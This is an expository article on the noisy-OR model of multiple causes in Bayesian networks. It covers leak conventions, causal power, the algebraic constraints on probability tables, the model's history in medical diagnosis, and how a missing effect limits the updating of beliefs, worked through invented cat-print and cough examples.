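# The noisy-OR model of causes and the limits it places on how far evidence can move beliefs

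## What is a noisy-OR, and what does it assume?

A noisy-OR is a rule for computing the probability of an effect that any of several causes can produce, such as a fever that any of several infections can bring on. One cause is enough to produce the effect, but no cause is certain to do so. For each cause, the rule needs the probability that the cause produces the effect when it is present. It usually also needs the probability that something left out of the model produces the effect. From these it gives the probability of the effect for every combination of causes. Computer scientists use the rule in diagnostic programs, and psychologists use the same formula to model how people judge causes. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, call it the most widely used function for effects with several causes.

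### Bayesian networks and Bayes' rule

The noisy-OR is usually one part of a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. Heckerman and Breese (1994), in *Causal Independence for Probability Assessment and Inference Using Bayesian Networks*, show a network for printing faults in the Windows operating system, where nodes such as "paper loaded" and "network up" lead by various routes to whether the printed output is right. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of states of its direct causes. Multiplying the matching entries from all the tables gives the probability that every node is in a particular state, and any other probability in the network can be calculated from sums of these products.

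Cruz and colleagues use the example of an invented illness carried by three kinds of mosquito. Even this small example needs a table with eight entries, about which people may have no clear intuitions, and each further cause doubles the number of entries. The noisy-OR fills in the whole table from one number for each cause and one for all other causes combined.

A table runs from causes to effect, but a doctor or a mechanic usually has to reason the other way, from an effect already seen to its likely cause. Bayes' rule does this. The probability of a cause before the evidence comes in is its prior, and the probability afterwards is its posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, where the odds of something are its probability divided by one minus that probability:

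posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the cause is present divided by its probability if the cause is absent. Henrion (1987), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, works through an example from a network for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. After a warm fall and some cold spells without snow cover, a plant pathologist put the probability of cold stress in the region at 0.95, which is odds of 19 to 1. Then no reports of cold stress arrived. The pathologist put the probability of receiving no reports at 0.025 if cold stress was present and 0.95 if it was absent, a likelihood ratio of about 0.026. The posterior odds are 19 × 0.026, or about 0.5, so the probability of cold stress drops to 0.33.

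The prior is whatever someone believed before seeing the evidence, while the likelihood ratio depends on the conditional probability table. Any restriction on the table therefore restricts the ratio, which limits how far a piece of evidence can move a belief.

### Building the formula

Srinivas (1993), in *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model*, explains the rule using an electronic OR gate, whose output is on whenever at least one of its inputs is on. Each input stands for a cause, the output stands for the effect, and each input has an unreliable wire. When cause i is present, its wire fails with probability q_i and the gate receives "off"; otherwise the gate receives "on". A wire never carries a signal from an absent cause, and the gate itself never errs.

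Call q_i the failure probability of cause i, and p_i = 1 − q_i its causal strength, the probability that the cause, when present, produces the effect through its own mechanism. The effect is absent exactly when the mechanism of every present cause has failed. If the failures are independent of one another, their probabilities multiply:

P(effect absent | causes) = product of q_i over the causes that are present

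The probability that the effect occurs is one minus the probability that every cause present fails to produce it. If every strength is 1, the rule becomes an ordinary logical OR.

As it stands, the formula makes the effect impossible when no listed cause is present, because there is nothing to multiply and an empty product equals 1. Few real effects behave like that, since no list of causes is complete. The usual repair is a leak, written λ, which is the probability that the effect occurs when every listed cause is absent. It works like one more cause that is always present and fails with probability 1 − λ:

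P(effect absent | causes) = (1 − λ) × product of q_i over the causes that are present

A cause can "fail" to produce its effect for different reasons. In Heckerman and Breese's printer example, a bug in the spooling software spoils the output for a particular font, so a document that does not use that font is unaffected. A shortage of disk space does no harm if the print job is small. The machine itself need not behave randomly, because the failure probability sums up details that the network leaves out, such as fonts and job sizes.

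### An example: paw prints in a house

Agosta (1991), in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions, a Property of "Noisy-Or" Models*, illustrates the noisy-OR with a visitor who sees cat prints in someone's house and wonders what kind of cat lives there. The candidates are a blue Persian and a short-haired red tabby. Agosta gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. A fifth of households keep a Persian (cause A), which leaves visible prints with probability 0.9. A tenth keep a tabby (cause B), which leaves them with probability 0.8. Prints also appear in 5 percent of houses with neither cat, perhaps because a neighbour's cat came in through a window.

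The failure probabilities are then 0.1 for the Persian and 0.2 for the tabby, and the leak is 0.05. With both cats in the house, prints are absent with probability 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.019. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Cats in the house | Share of houses | P(no prints) | P(prints) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tabby only | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Persian only | 0.18 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
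| Both | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.981 |

The last two columns come from the noisy-OR. The shares of houses come from the priors, assuming that owning one kind of cat is independent of owning the other. The average of the last column, weighted by these shares, is the overall probability of finding prints, about 0.28.

### What has to be true for the formula to hold

Each cause in a noisy-OR must be able to produce the effect by itself. Drużdżel, in the lecture *"Canonical" Models*, lists this first among the conditions for using the model in practice. Cats leaving prints meet the condition, since a Persian can leave them without a tabby. The condition fails for a lit cigarette and a dry forest, which Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, uses as an example of factors that start a fire jointly. No pair of separate strengths properly describes their joint effect.

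The noisy-OR also restricts what can count as a cause. Díez (1993), in *Parameter adjustment in Bayes networks*, notes that a link in an OR-gate means "U produces X". A disease or a fault fits this meaning because it can be absent, in which case it contributes nothing. A patient's sex doesn't fit because it has no "absent" state, and a patient's age is at most a factor that shifts the probabilities. *Privileged (Default) Causal Cognition* (2018) defends the noisy-OR as the natural default when causes and effects are either present or absent, but calls its applicability highly restricted because so many variables come in degrees.

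The mechanisms must fail independently, an assumption that is easy to violate without noticing. Suppose cats leave visible prints only when the garden is muddy, so dry weather makes both mechanisms fail. In the extreme case, the Persian never fails unless the tabby fails too. Both then fail together with probability 0.1, instead of the 0.02 the formula gives, and a house with both cats shows prints with probability 0.905 instead of 0.981, the same as a house with only the Persian. Drużdżel also requires any unmodelled causes, which the leak represents, to be independent of the modelled ones. If cat owners install cat flaps and strays use them, the leak is larger in houses with cats and a single λ no longer fits.

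Finally, the noisy-OR assumes that no cause prevents the effect. Each present cause multiplies the probability that the effect is absent by a number between 0 and 1, so adding a cause can never make the effect less probable. A Persian that frightened the tabby into staying under the bed would violate this assumption. Preventive causes need a different kind of gate.

The noisy-OR formula takes the present causes as given, so it does not depend on how often they occur together. Independence of the mechanisms is an assumption about what happens once the causes are present. Whether the causes themselves are independent is a separate question about which of them tend to be present. *How multiple causes combine* (2015) treats the two assumptions as separate constraints on causal inference. Cruz and colleagues include both in their definition of the noisy-OR, which is convenient for their experiment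 but stricter than the formula needs. If half of all Persian owners also kept a tabby, the share of houses with both cats would rise from 0.02 to 0.10, but the probability of prints in such a house would still be 0.981.

The independence of the causes still matters because it affects what we can infer about each cat from the prints. For this reason, Agosta adds a footnote to the cat example saying that owning a Persian should not in itself make a household more or less likely to own a tabby.

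### Two ways to state a strength when there is a leak

Once a model has a leak, "the probability that the cause produces the effect" can mean two things, and Drużdżel phrases both as questions for an expert. Under Henrion's convention, the expert gives the probability of the effect when the cause is present and all other *modelled* causes are absent. This probability includes the leak, which can still produce the effect. Under Díez's convention, the expert gives the probability when the cause is present and all other causes, *modelled and unmodelled*, are absent, which excludes the leak.

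The causal strength p_i follows Díez. Write r_i for Henrion's number. With only cause i present, the effect fails to occur if both the leak and the cause fail, so 1 − r_i = (1 − λ)(1 − p_i). Rearranging gives the conversion in each direction:

r_i = λ + (1 − λ) × p_i

p_i = (r_i − λ) / (1 − λ)

The difference is small for the cats. The Persian's strength is 0.9 on Díez's convention and 0.905 on Henrion's, and the tabby's is 0.8 or 0.81. Henrion's apple tree example has a larger leak. Late-season growth, which leaves a tree more open to cold damage, has a probability of 0.1 with none of its listed causes present and 0.6 after a warm fall alone. The strength of a warm fall without the leak is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 0.56. Putting the 0.6 straight into the leaky formula would count the leak twice and give 0.64 for a warm fall alone. The gap is much larger with a leak of 0.5, where an r_i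 of 0.6 corresponds to a strength of only 0.2.

Both conventions produce the same tables, but each has an advantage. Henrion's r_i can be estimated directly from records of actual cases because it includes the effect of unknown causes, and nobody can pick out the cases in which all of those were absent. Díez's p_i stays the same if a modeller later takes one cause out of the leak and lists it separately, whereas every r_i changes because the leak shrinks.

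### Recovering a strength from frequencies

Often there is no expert to ask, only a record of how frequently the effect occurs with and without a cause c. Other causes, known and unknown, are acting in both groups. Cheng showed how to extract the strength of c anyway, and named the result causal power:

p = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (1 − P(e | not c))

If the other causes are just as common when c is present as when it is absent, they produce the effect at the same rate, P(e | not c), in both groups. In the group with c, the cause can change the outcome only in the remaining cases, a share of 1 − P(e | not c), and it produces the effect in a fraction p of them. The effect's frequency therefore rises by p × (1 − P(e | not c)), and dividing this rise by 1 − P(e | not c) gives p. The conversion from Henrion's number to Díez's uses the same arithmetic, with the leak in place of the total contribution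 of all other causes.

In the cat example, prints appear in 84.42 percent of houses with a tabby and 22.1 percent of houses without one, because some houses without a tabby have a Persian or a visiting stray. The difference is 0.6232. Dividing it by 0.779, the fraction of houses without a tabby that have no prints, gives the tabby's strength, 0.8. We can calculate this without knowing the Persian's strength or the leak.

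This works only if the other causes occur independently of c. In Cheng's example, an observer notices that breast-feeding mothers are more often absent-minded than other mothers of infants. If they also get up more at night, sleep deprivation could account for the whole difference. In the cat example, suppose that half of the households with a Persian also have a tabby, but only a tenth of other households do. The formula then gives 0.89 for the tabby, which is too high because the Persians in the same houses also leave prints. If the other cause is on record, comparing only houses without a Persian gives the correct value again, (0.81 − 0.05) / 0.95 = 0.8.

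That remedy works only if some houses have a tabby and no Persian. Glymour (1998), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, considers the case where the second cause never occurs without the first, because only the first brings it about. The strength of the second cause then cannot be estimated from observation alone, but it can be estimated from an experiment that introduces the second cause where the first is absent.

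To estimate a cause's strength, the effect must also sometimes be absent when the cause is absent. Cheng recounts an allergy test in which a doctor scratched the skin and put a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out on every scratch, including those with no food, so the doctor could not tell whether any of the foods caused them. In the formula, both frequencies are 1 and the result is zero divided by zero. The estimate becomes unreliable well before that point. If the effect occurs in 95 percent of cases without the cause, an error of one percentage point in P(e | c) changes the estimated strength by twenty percentage points.

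Glymour shows that if an unobserved preventive cause sometimes blocks a cause c from producing the effect, the frequencies no longer determine the strength of c. A hidden factor that blocks only a different cause does not create this problem, because it only lowers the background rate.

### Where the model came from

The idea is older than Bayesian networks. Heckerman (1993), in *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference*, traces the noisy-OR to the statistician I. J. Good's work on a causal calculus in 1961, followed by Patrick Suppes in 1970, Habbema in 1976, and Kim and Pearl in 1983. Good measured the tendency of one event to cause another as the log of a ratio: the probability that the effect is absent without the cause, divided by the probability that it is absent with the cause. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, include both this measure and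 Cheng's in a survey of a dozen measures of causation.

In a noisy-OR with independent causes that ratio is 1/q_i, so Good's measure is −ln q_i. Multiplying failure probabilities corresponds to adding the values of Good's measure. The Persian contributes 2.30, the tabby 1.61 and the leak 0.05, for a total of 3.96. The 0.019 in the table is e^−3.96.

Much of the later demand for the noisy-OR came from medical diagnosis. Internist-1, a knowledge base that Miller and colleagues described in 1982, and its successor QMR linked diseases directly to findings such as pale skin. In the mid-1980s Parker and Miller built an extension called CPCS for liver and bile disease, which placed intermediate states such as anaemia between diseases and findings. *Abstraction in Belief Networks* (Provan, 1995) describes a Bayesian network derived from CPCS. The network has 448 nodes and more than 900 arrows, and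 it uses a leaky noisy-OR for every causal influence.

Sources differ slightly on who introduced the gate into computer science. Heckerman and Breese credit Kim and Pearl's 1983 paper, while Provan credits Judea Pearl in 1986 and, independently, Peng and Reggia in the same year. Most later authors cite Pearl's 1988 book. Henrion added the leak in 1987, calling it a base rate for "all other causes".

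Cheng arrived at the formula through psychology, while trying to explain how people form beliefs about causes from observed frequencies. Glymour then showed that her theory tacitly uses a noisy-OR for causes that promote an effect. Heckerman and Breese had by then described a wider family of models, which they named causal independence, where each cause acts through its own independent mechanism and a fixed rule combines the results. Díez and Druzdzel (2006), in *Canonical probabilistic models for knowledge engineering*, call this family independence of causal influence. The noisy-OR is the member whose combining rule is OR. It is still in use; for example, *Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) applies noisy gates, with and without a leak, to teaching software.

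## Which probability tables can a noisy-OR produce?

With n causes, an unrestricted table has 2^n free entries. In *The Hidden Elegance of Causal Interaction Models*, Renooij and van der Gaag count only n for a noisy-OR without a leak. A leak also frees the entry where no cause is present, for a total of n + 1. These determine the other 2^n − (n + 1) entries, so a table must satisfy that many equations for a noisy-OR with a leak to reproduce it.

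| Causes | Entries in a free table | Numbers in a leaky noisy-OR | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 26 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 1,013 |
| 17 | 131,072 | 18 | 131,054 |

With a single cause, the probability table doesn't have to satisfy any equation. The only requirement is that the cause doesn't make the effect less likely. The constraints particular to the noisy-OR apply only when there are two or more causes.

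### Deriving the equations

Write P(absent | S) for the probability that the effect is absent when the causes in the set S are present and all other listed causes are absent. With no cause present this is 1 − λ, and with only cause i present it is (1 − λ) × q_i. Dividing the second by the first gives q_i, so the failure probability of each cause is a ratio of two entries in the table. Putting these ratios back into the noisy-OR formula gives

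P(absent | S) = P(absent | none) × product over i in S of [P(absent | i alone) / P(absent | none)]

Each of the |S| causes in the set contributes one division by P(absent | none), and there is one such factor in front. Collecting them:

P(absent | S) = P(absent | none)^(1 − |S|) × product over i in S of P(absent | i alone)

When S is empty or contains one cause, both sides are identical, so the equation imposes no constraint. For every larger set, it fixes one entry that appears in no other equation, so none of these equations is redundant. Ten causes form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 848 larger sets, which add up to the 1,013 in the table above.

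A table can satisfy all the equations and still not be a noisy-OR. Suppose an effect is absent with probability 0.2 when neither of two causes is present, 0.4 with either one alone and 0.8 with both. The equation holds, since 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.8, but each "cause" makes the effect less likely and its failure probability would have to be 2. The noisy-OR therefore also requires n inequalities:

P(absent | i alone) ≤ P(absent | none), for each cause i

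Together, the equations and inequalities guarantee that adding a cause to any combination never lowers the chance of the effect. If a table satisfies all of them, and the effect is sometimes absent when no cause is present, the λ and q_i calculated from its entries reproduce the whole table.

The inequalities are much weaker than the equations. In the cat example from the previous section, the probability of prints is 0.905 in a house with only a Persian and 0.81 with only a tabby. If we know only that a second cat never makes prints less likely, the probability with both cats could be anything from 0.905 to 1, whereas the noisy-OR equation requires 0.981. In the muddy-garden case, where the Persian never fails to leave prints unless the tabby also fails, the probability is 0.905, which satisfies the inequalities but not the equation.

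If a limit on how far evidence can move beliefs follows from the inequalities alone, it holds for every model whose causes only raise the chance of the effect. Limits that depend on the equations are specific to the noisy-OR.

### Testing a given table

You can test a table by reading the leak from the row with no causes and each failure probability from a single-cause row, then comparing the formula's predictions with the remaining rows. Here is an invented table for a cough with three possible causes.

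| Diseases present | P(cough) | P(no cough) | Noisy-OR prediction for P(no cough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | gives λ = 0.1 |
| Flu | 0.64 | 0.36 | gives q = 0.36 / 0.90 = 0.4 |
| Bronchitis | 0.82 | 0.18 | gives q = 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.55 | 0.45 | gives q = 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5 |
| Flu and bronchitis | 0.928 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Flu and tuberculosis | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
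| Bronchitis and tuberculosis | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.036 |

The strengths are 0.6 for flu, 0.8 for bronchitis and 0.5 for tuberculosis. All three pairs fit a noisy-OR with these strengths, but the last row does not, so this table is not a noisy-OR. Checking causes two at a time, with the others absent, is not enough to establish that a table is a noisy-OR.

The table puts the probability of a cough at 0.99 and the noisy-OR puts it at 0.964, a small difference that has a large effect when reasoning from a missing cough. If a patient is known to have flu and bronchitis and isn't coughing, the likelihood ratio for tuberculosis is 0.01 / 0.072, or about 0.14, under the table and 0.5 under the noisy-OR. Evidence can move a belief by quite different amounts under two tables even when all their probabilities are close, because the likelihood ratio divides one small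 number by another.

When applied to real tables, the exact test needs some tolerance for rounding. Vomlel and Tichavský (2014), in *On tensor rank of conditional probability tables in Bayesian networks*, note that people typically give these probabilities to two decimal places. Rounding 0.036 to 0.04 changes it by a ninth, so even an expert who had a noisy-OR in mind would write down a table that fails the exact test.

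The method also breaks down if the effect always occurs when no listed cause is present, as in Cheng's allergy test.

### Two causes and the zero determinant

With two causes there is only one equation, and multiplying it through by P(absent | none) gives a symmetrical form:

P(absent | both) × P(absent | neither) = P(absent | A alone) × P(absent | B alone)

Setting out the cat example as a square, with the probability of finding no prints in each cell, makes the pattern visible.

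| P(no prints) | Persian | No Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby | 0.019 | 0.19 |
| No tabby | 0.095 | 0.95 |

The top row is 0.2 times the bottom row, and the left column is 0.1 times the right column, where 0.2 and 0.1 are the failure probabilities of the tabby and the Persian. Each cell is the product of 0.95, a number for its row (0.2 or 1) and a number for its column (0.1 or 1). Such a table is called an outer product and has rank one. For a two-by-two table, rank one means that the two diagonals have equal products, so the determinant, which is the difference between those products, is zero. Here 0.019 × 0.95 and 0.095 × 0.19 both equal 0.01805.

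Agosta explains the pattern through likelihood ratios. Finding no prints has a likelihood ratio for the Persian of 0.019 / 0.19 if there is a tabby in the house and 0.095 / 0.95 if there isn't. Both are 0.1, so the visitor can update their belief about the Persian without knowing anything about the tabby. Agosta generalises this in Proposition 1. If the table for one state of the effect is proportional to an outer product, then causes that were independent beforehand stay independent once someone observes that state. By Proposition 2, the noisy-OR meets this condition for the state in which the effect is absent.

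Agosta writes the general two-cause table of this kind, which he calls the singular matrix model, with three numbers a, b and c:

| P(effect absent) | A present | A absent |
|---|---|---|
| B present | abc | (1 − a)bc |
| B absent | a(1 − b)c | (1 − a)(1 − b)c |

A leaky noisy-OR with two causes also has three numbers, and Agosta matches the two sets. The match as printed contains a mistake. It sets c equal to q0, Agosta's symbol for 1 − λ. But 1 − λ is the probability in the bottom right cell, which is (1 − a)(1 − b)c, so the correct value is

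c = (1 − λ) / ((1 − a)(1 − b))

Dividing the left column by the right gives a / (1 − a) as the failure probability of A, and dividing the top row by the bottom gives b / (1 − b) for B. The paper swaps these two expressions, judging by its own noisy-OR matrix. For the cats, a is 0.091, b is 0.167 and c is 1.254, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. Setting c to 0.95 would give a house without cats a 0.72 chance of having no prints, but the table gives 0.95.

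The slip doesn't affect Agosta's conclusion. A failure probability can't exceed 1, so a and b can't exceed 1/2 in a noisy-OR. With a singular matrix, they can be anywhere between 0 and 1, which gives four cases depending on whether each is above or below 1/2. The noisy-OR is the case where both are below. The other three are the same table with its rows swapped, its columns swapped, or both.

Swapping means exchanging "present" and "absent" for a cause. Suppose a cleaner who wipes the floors replaces the tabby in the example, and prints are absent with these probabilities: 0.475 with neither cleaner nor Persian, 0.95 with the cleaner alone, 0.0475 with the Persian alone and 0.095 with both. The determinant is zero, but because the cleaner makes prints less likely, this is a noisy-OR of Persian and "no cleaner", not of Persian and cleaner. The cleaner's absence has a strength of 0.5. The arithmetic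 works, although treating somebody's absence as producing paw prints stretches the usual meaning of a cause.

### Why the determinant cannot be zero in both states

Agosta shows that unless one of the causes is irrelevant, no table keeps the causes independent both when the effect is present and when it is absent. He leaves out the algebra, which is short.

Call the four probabilities of an absent effect r (both causes), s (B alone), t (A alone) and u (neither). A zero determinant for the absent effect means ru = st. The probabilities of a present effect are 1 − r, 1 − s, 1 − t and 1 − u, so a zero determinant there means

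(1 − r)(1 − u) = (1 − s)(1 − t)

Multiplying out and cancelling ru against st leaves r + u = s + t, so r and u have the same sum and product as s and t. Two numbers with a given sum and product are the roots of one quadratic equation, so the two pairs must be identical. Either r = s and u = t, and A makes no difference to the effect, or r = t and u = s, and B makes no difference.

The determinant for the present effect is therefore nonzero in any noisy-OR with two working causes and a leak below 1, so seeing the effect makes independent causes dependent. The later discussion of explaining away covers the determinant's sign, which decides the direction of the dependence.

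### Adding logarithms

For more than two causes, logarithms are easier to work with than determinants. As with Good's measure, they turn the formula's product into a sum:

ln P(absent | S) = ln(1 − λ) + sum of ln q_i over the causes in S

Vomlel (2015), in *Generalizations of the Noisy-Or Model*, uses this to classify the noisy-OR as a generalized linear model, in which some function of a probability equals a weighted sum of the inputs. The weight of each cause is ln q_i, which is never positive. This version has to leave out any cause that never fails, because its q_i is zero and the logarithm of zero is infinite. A free table on the same scale would also need a term for every pair of causes, every triple and so on. The noisy-OR sets all 2^n − (n + 1) of these extra terms to zero.

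Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, also uses one number per cause plus a constant, but it adds up log odds instead of log probabilities of absence. When fitted to the first three rows of the cat table, it gives a probability of 0.0013 that a house with both cats has no prints, while the noisy-OR gives 0.019. Choosing a noisy-OR therefore means assuming that causes add up on the scale of log probabilities of absence.

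Vomlel also extends the swapping of "present" and "absent" to any number of causes. A factor that makes the effect less likely has a positive weight, and reversing its labels makes the weight negative. This works only if the constant plus all the positive weights is at most zero. Otherwise, the formula would give some combination of factors a probability above 1 that the effect is absent. For example, if the effect is absent with probability 0.4 when neither factor is present and 0.8 when either one is present alone, the formula gives 1.6 when both are present.

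### Two products for the whole table

Rank one describes only the half of the table where the effect is absent. Each entry in the other half is one minus the matching entry in the first, so the complete table is

P(present | S) = 1 − (1 − λ) × product of q_i over the causes in S

P(absent | S) = 0 + (1 − λ) × product of q_i over the causes in S

The first term on the right is 1 or 0, depending only on the state of the effect. The second is the same product in both lines, with a minus or a plus sign. Each term is a product of separate factors, one for the effect and one for each cause. Vomlel and Tichavský treat a probability table as a tensor, an array of numbers with one index for each variable. A tensor has rank one if every entry is a product of one factor per index, and the rank of any other tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. The noisy-OR table has rank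 two for any number of causes, provided at least one of them changes the probability of the effect.

Rank two is a looser condition than being a noisy-OR. If the visitor overlooks existing prints one time in ten, the probability of seeing none is 0.1 + 0.9 × P(no prints). That table still has rank two, but because of the added constant it no longer satisfies the noisy-OR equation. Vomlel and Tichavský find that about 40 percent of 492 tables from published networks lie within 0.001 of a rank-two table, but this doesn't imply that 40 percent are noisy-ORs.

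The two-term form makes calculation much faster. If the causes are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so we can average over each cat separately:

P(no prints) = 0.95 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.95 × 0.82 × 0.92 = 0.717

This gives the same 0.28 for finding prints as averaging the four rows did. With 17 independent causes, the calculation takes 17 short sums instead of averaging 131,072 rows.

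Programs for large networks build on this. *Quickscore*, Heckerman's 1989 algorithm for a medical network called QMR-DT, uses the absent half of the table. *Inference for Multiplicative Models* (2012) explains that it is fast because the causes are independent given a negative finding. For a finding that is present, a program has to keep both terms. *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (Takikawa and D'Ambrosio, 2013), a paper from the late 1990s, does this by adding a hidden variable with two states, one for each term. A table with the entries 1, −1, 1 and 0 connects this variable to the effect, and the table's size doesn't depend on the number of causes. Summing over the hidden variable adds the two terms, so a standard inference program can use the network without modification.

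The −1 is not a probability, and the hidden variable is only a device for the calculation. Madsen and D'Ambrosio (1999) point out in *A Factorized Representation of Independence of Causal Influence and Lazy Propagation* that the entries in these tables therefore need not add up to 1, so a program that normally skips a sum because it must equal 1 can't do so here.

Renooij and van der Gaag avoid negative numbers by replacing the single table with a chain of small ones. Each link records whether any of the causes considered so far has produced the effect. For 17 causes without a leak, the chain needs 66 numbers, most of them zeros and ones, and each strength appears in only one place. They argue that the chain also makes a network easier to maintain. Most software expands a noisy-OR into its full table, which hides the dependencies between the entries. Someone who corrects a single row of that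 table will usually break the equations without noticing.

### The saving in a medical network

The CPCS network for liver and bile disease, from the previous section, shows how large the saving can be. Koller's lecture slides, *Independence of Causal Influence*, give 133,931,430 parameters before the simplification and 8,254 after it, a reduction by a factor of about 16,000. Koller credits *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* by Pradhan, Provan and colleagues (2013), which dates from 1994 and was the first paper to describe the network. The paper gives the formulas for counting parameters but neither total.

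Many quantities in CPCS have more than two states. A disease can be absent, mild, moderate or severe, so the network uses the noisy-MAX, a generalisation of the noisy-OR in which each cause independently produces some level of the effect and the highest level wins. For an effect with s levels, the formulas in the paper are:

full table: (s − 1) × product of the numbers of levels of the causes

noisy-MAX: (s − 1) × sum of the numbers of levels of the causes

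For an effect with four levels and ten causes of four levels each, a full table needs 3 × 4^10 = 3,145,728 numbers, while a noisy-MAX needs at most 3 × 40 = 120. The noisy-MAX needs fewer than 120 in practice, because that count includes entries for absent causes, which the model fixes in advance.

Pradhan and colleagues converted frequency weights from the older knowledge base, on a scale from 0 to 5, into probabilities instead of asking experts for thousands of separate ones. They then had to assess a little over 560 more, for the priors of predisposing factors and for the leaks. Nobody filled in the 134 million entries of the full tables, so the figures show how much the model assumes but not whether those assumptions are right.

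Estimating fewer numbers also requires less data. Vomlel tested this on artificial records of three causes and one effect, each with three levels. A free table needed 54 numbers and a simplified noisy-MAX needed four. About 1,000 records were enough to estimate the four numbers well, while the estimates of the free table were much less accurate. But Vomlel generated the records from the simplified model, so the result shows the benefit only when the model's restriction is true.

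Researchers also used CPCS to test how much the restriction speeds up calculation. Zhang (2013) used a version with 422 nodes in *Inference with Causal Independence in the CPSC Network*, a 1995 paper whose title misspells the network's name. An algorithm that kept each cause's contribution separate could calculate the probabilities of 420 of the nodes when there was no evidence. With twenty observations, it answered 69 of 100 random queries. Takikawa and D'Ambrosio then calculated the probabilities of all 422 nodes without evidence, although some have as many as 17 direct causes. The hardest node took less than four seconds on a 300 MHz Pentium II.

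## How far can a missing effect lower belief in a cause?

The half of a noisy-OR table in which the effect is absent is a single product, which makes a missing effect the simplest evidence to reason from. Pick one cause, i, and let Q stand for the probability that the effect would be absent if cause i were absent, averaged over whatever we don't know about the other causes. If cause i is present, one more mechanism has to fail, and it fails with probability q_i regardless of the rest:

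P(effect absent | i absent) = Q

P(effect absent | i present) = q_i × Q

The likelihood ratio is q_i × Q divided by Q, so Q cancels:

odds of cause i after a missing effect = q_i × odds of cause i before

This assumes that cause i is independent of the other causes, or that we already know which of them are present. Otherwise Q would not be the same in both lines.

A visitor searches a house for paw prints and finds none. The tabby's probability was 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9, and its failure probability is 0.2. Its odds therefore fall to 0.2 / 9, or 0.0222, and its probability to about 0.022. The Persian's failure probability is 0.1, so its probability falls from 0.2 to 0.024.

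The leak plays no part in this. Suppose strays left prints in half of all houses instead of 5 percent. A clean floor would then be rarer by the same factor with or without a tabby. Its probability would drop from 0.156 to 0.082 in houses with a tabby and from 0.779 to 0.41 in houses without one, so the ratio between the two kinds of house would stay at 0.2. Knowing whether there is a Persian doesn't change the ratio either, as the previous section showed.

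*Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019), which uses noisy-ORs to model diseases and their symptoms, defines the failure probability as this same ratio. It divides the probability that the effect is absent when someone *makes* the cause present by the probability that it is absent when someone makes the cause absent. Medical statisticians call this kind of ratio a relative risk, so a failure probability is the relative risk of the effect's absence. The noisy-OR assumes that these relative risks multiply across causes.

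### When a missing effect refutes a cause

The table shows how far one missing effect lowers belief in causes of different strengths, from three starting points.

| Strength | Odds multiplied by | From 0.1 to | From 0.5 to | From 0.9 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.333 | 0.818 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.022 | 0.167 | 0.643 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.091 | 0.474 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
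| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A missing effect lowers the probability of a cause to zero only if the cause has strength 1. A cause that works half the time keeps half its odds, and nothing else in the model can make the missing effect lower them further. Lowering a cause's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 requires a strength of about 0.99, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.01 requires about 0.999.

The strength used here has to exclude the leak. In the first section's example, with a leak of 0.5, a figure of 60 percent that included the leak corresponded to a strength of 0.2. A missing effect therefore multiplies the odds of the cause by 0.8, lowering its probability from 0.5 to 0.44. Subtracting the 60 percent from 1 and multiplying the odds by 0.4 would give 0.29, which wrongly counts the leak's failure to produce the effect as evidence against the cause.

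In any model where a cause only raises the chance of its effect and is independent of the other causes, a missing effect can't make that cause more probable, because the likelihood ratio is never above 1. In a noisy-OR, the ratio is also the same whichever other causes are present. In the previous section's cough table, which is not a noisy-OR, the ratio for tuberculosis depended on which other diseases the patient had.

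When causes are not independent, a missing effect can also lower belief in a cause indirectly. Suppose that half of the households with a Persian also keep a tabby, compared with a tenth of other households, so that 18 percent of all households have a tabby. Finding no prints then lowers the probability of a tabby from 0.18 to 0.024, which multiplies its odds by 0.11 instead of the 0.2 that would apply if the causes were independent. The odds fall further because the missing prints also make a Persian less likely, and tabbies are rarer in households without one. A missing effect can rule out a weak cause completely if that cause never occurs without another whose strength is 1.

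### Why the causes stay independent

Suppose the visitor finds no prints, and then a Persian walks in. Under the noisy-OR, this should not change what the visitor thinks about the tabby, whose probability was 0.022 after the search and stays there.

If the cats were independent before the search, they remain independent after it finds no prints, because the absent half of the table has zero determinant. The prior probability of each combination of cats is a number for the Persian times a number for the tabby. The probability of finding no prints given each combination factors the same way, apart from a constant. The product of these two probabilities therefore also has one factor per cat, which means the cats are still independent. In the example, the probability of both cats after a fruitless search is 0.00053, which is 0.0244 × 0.0217.

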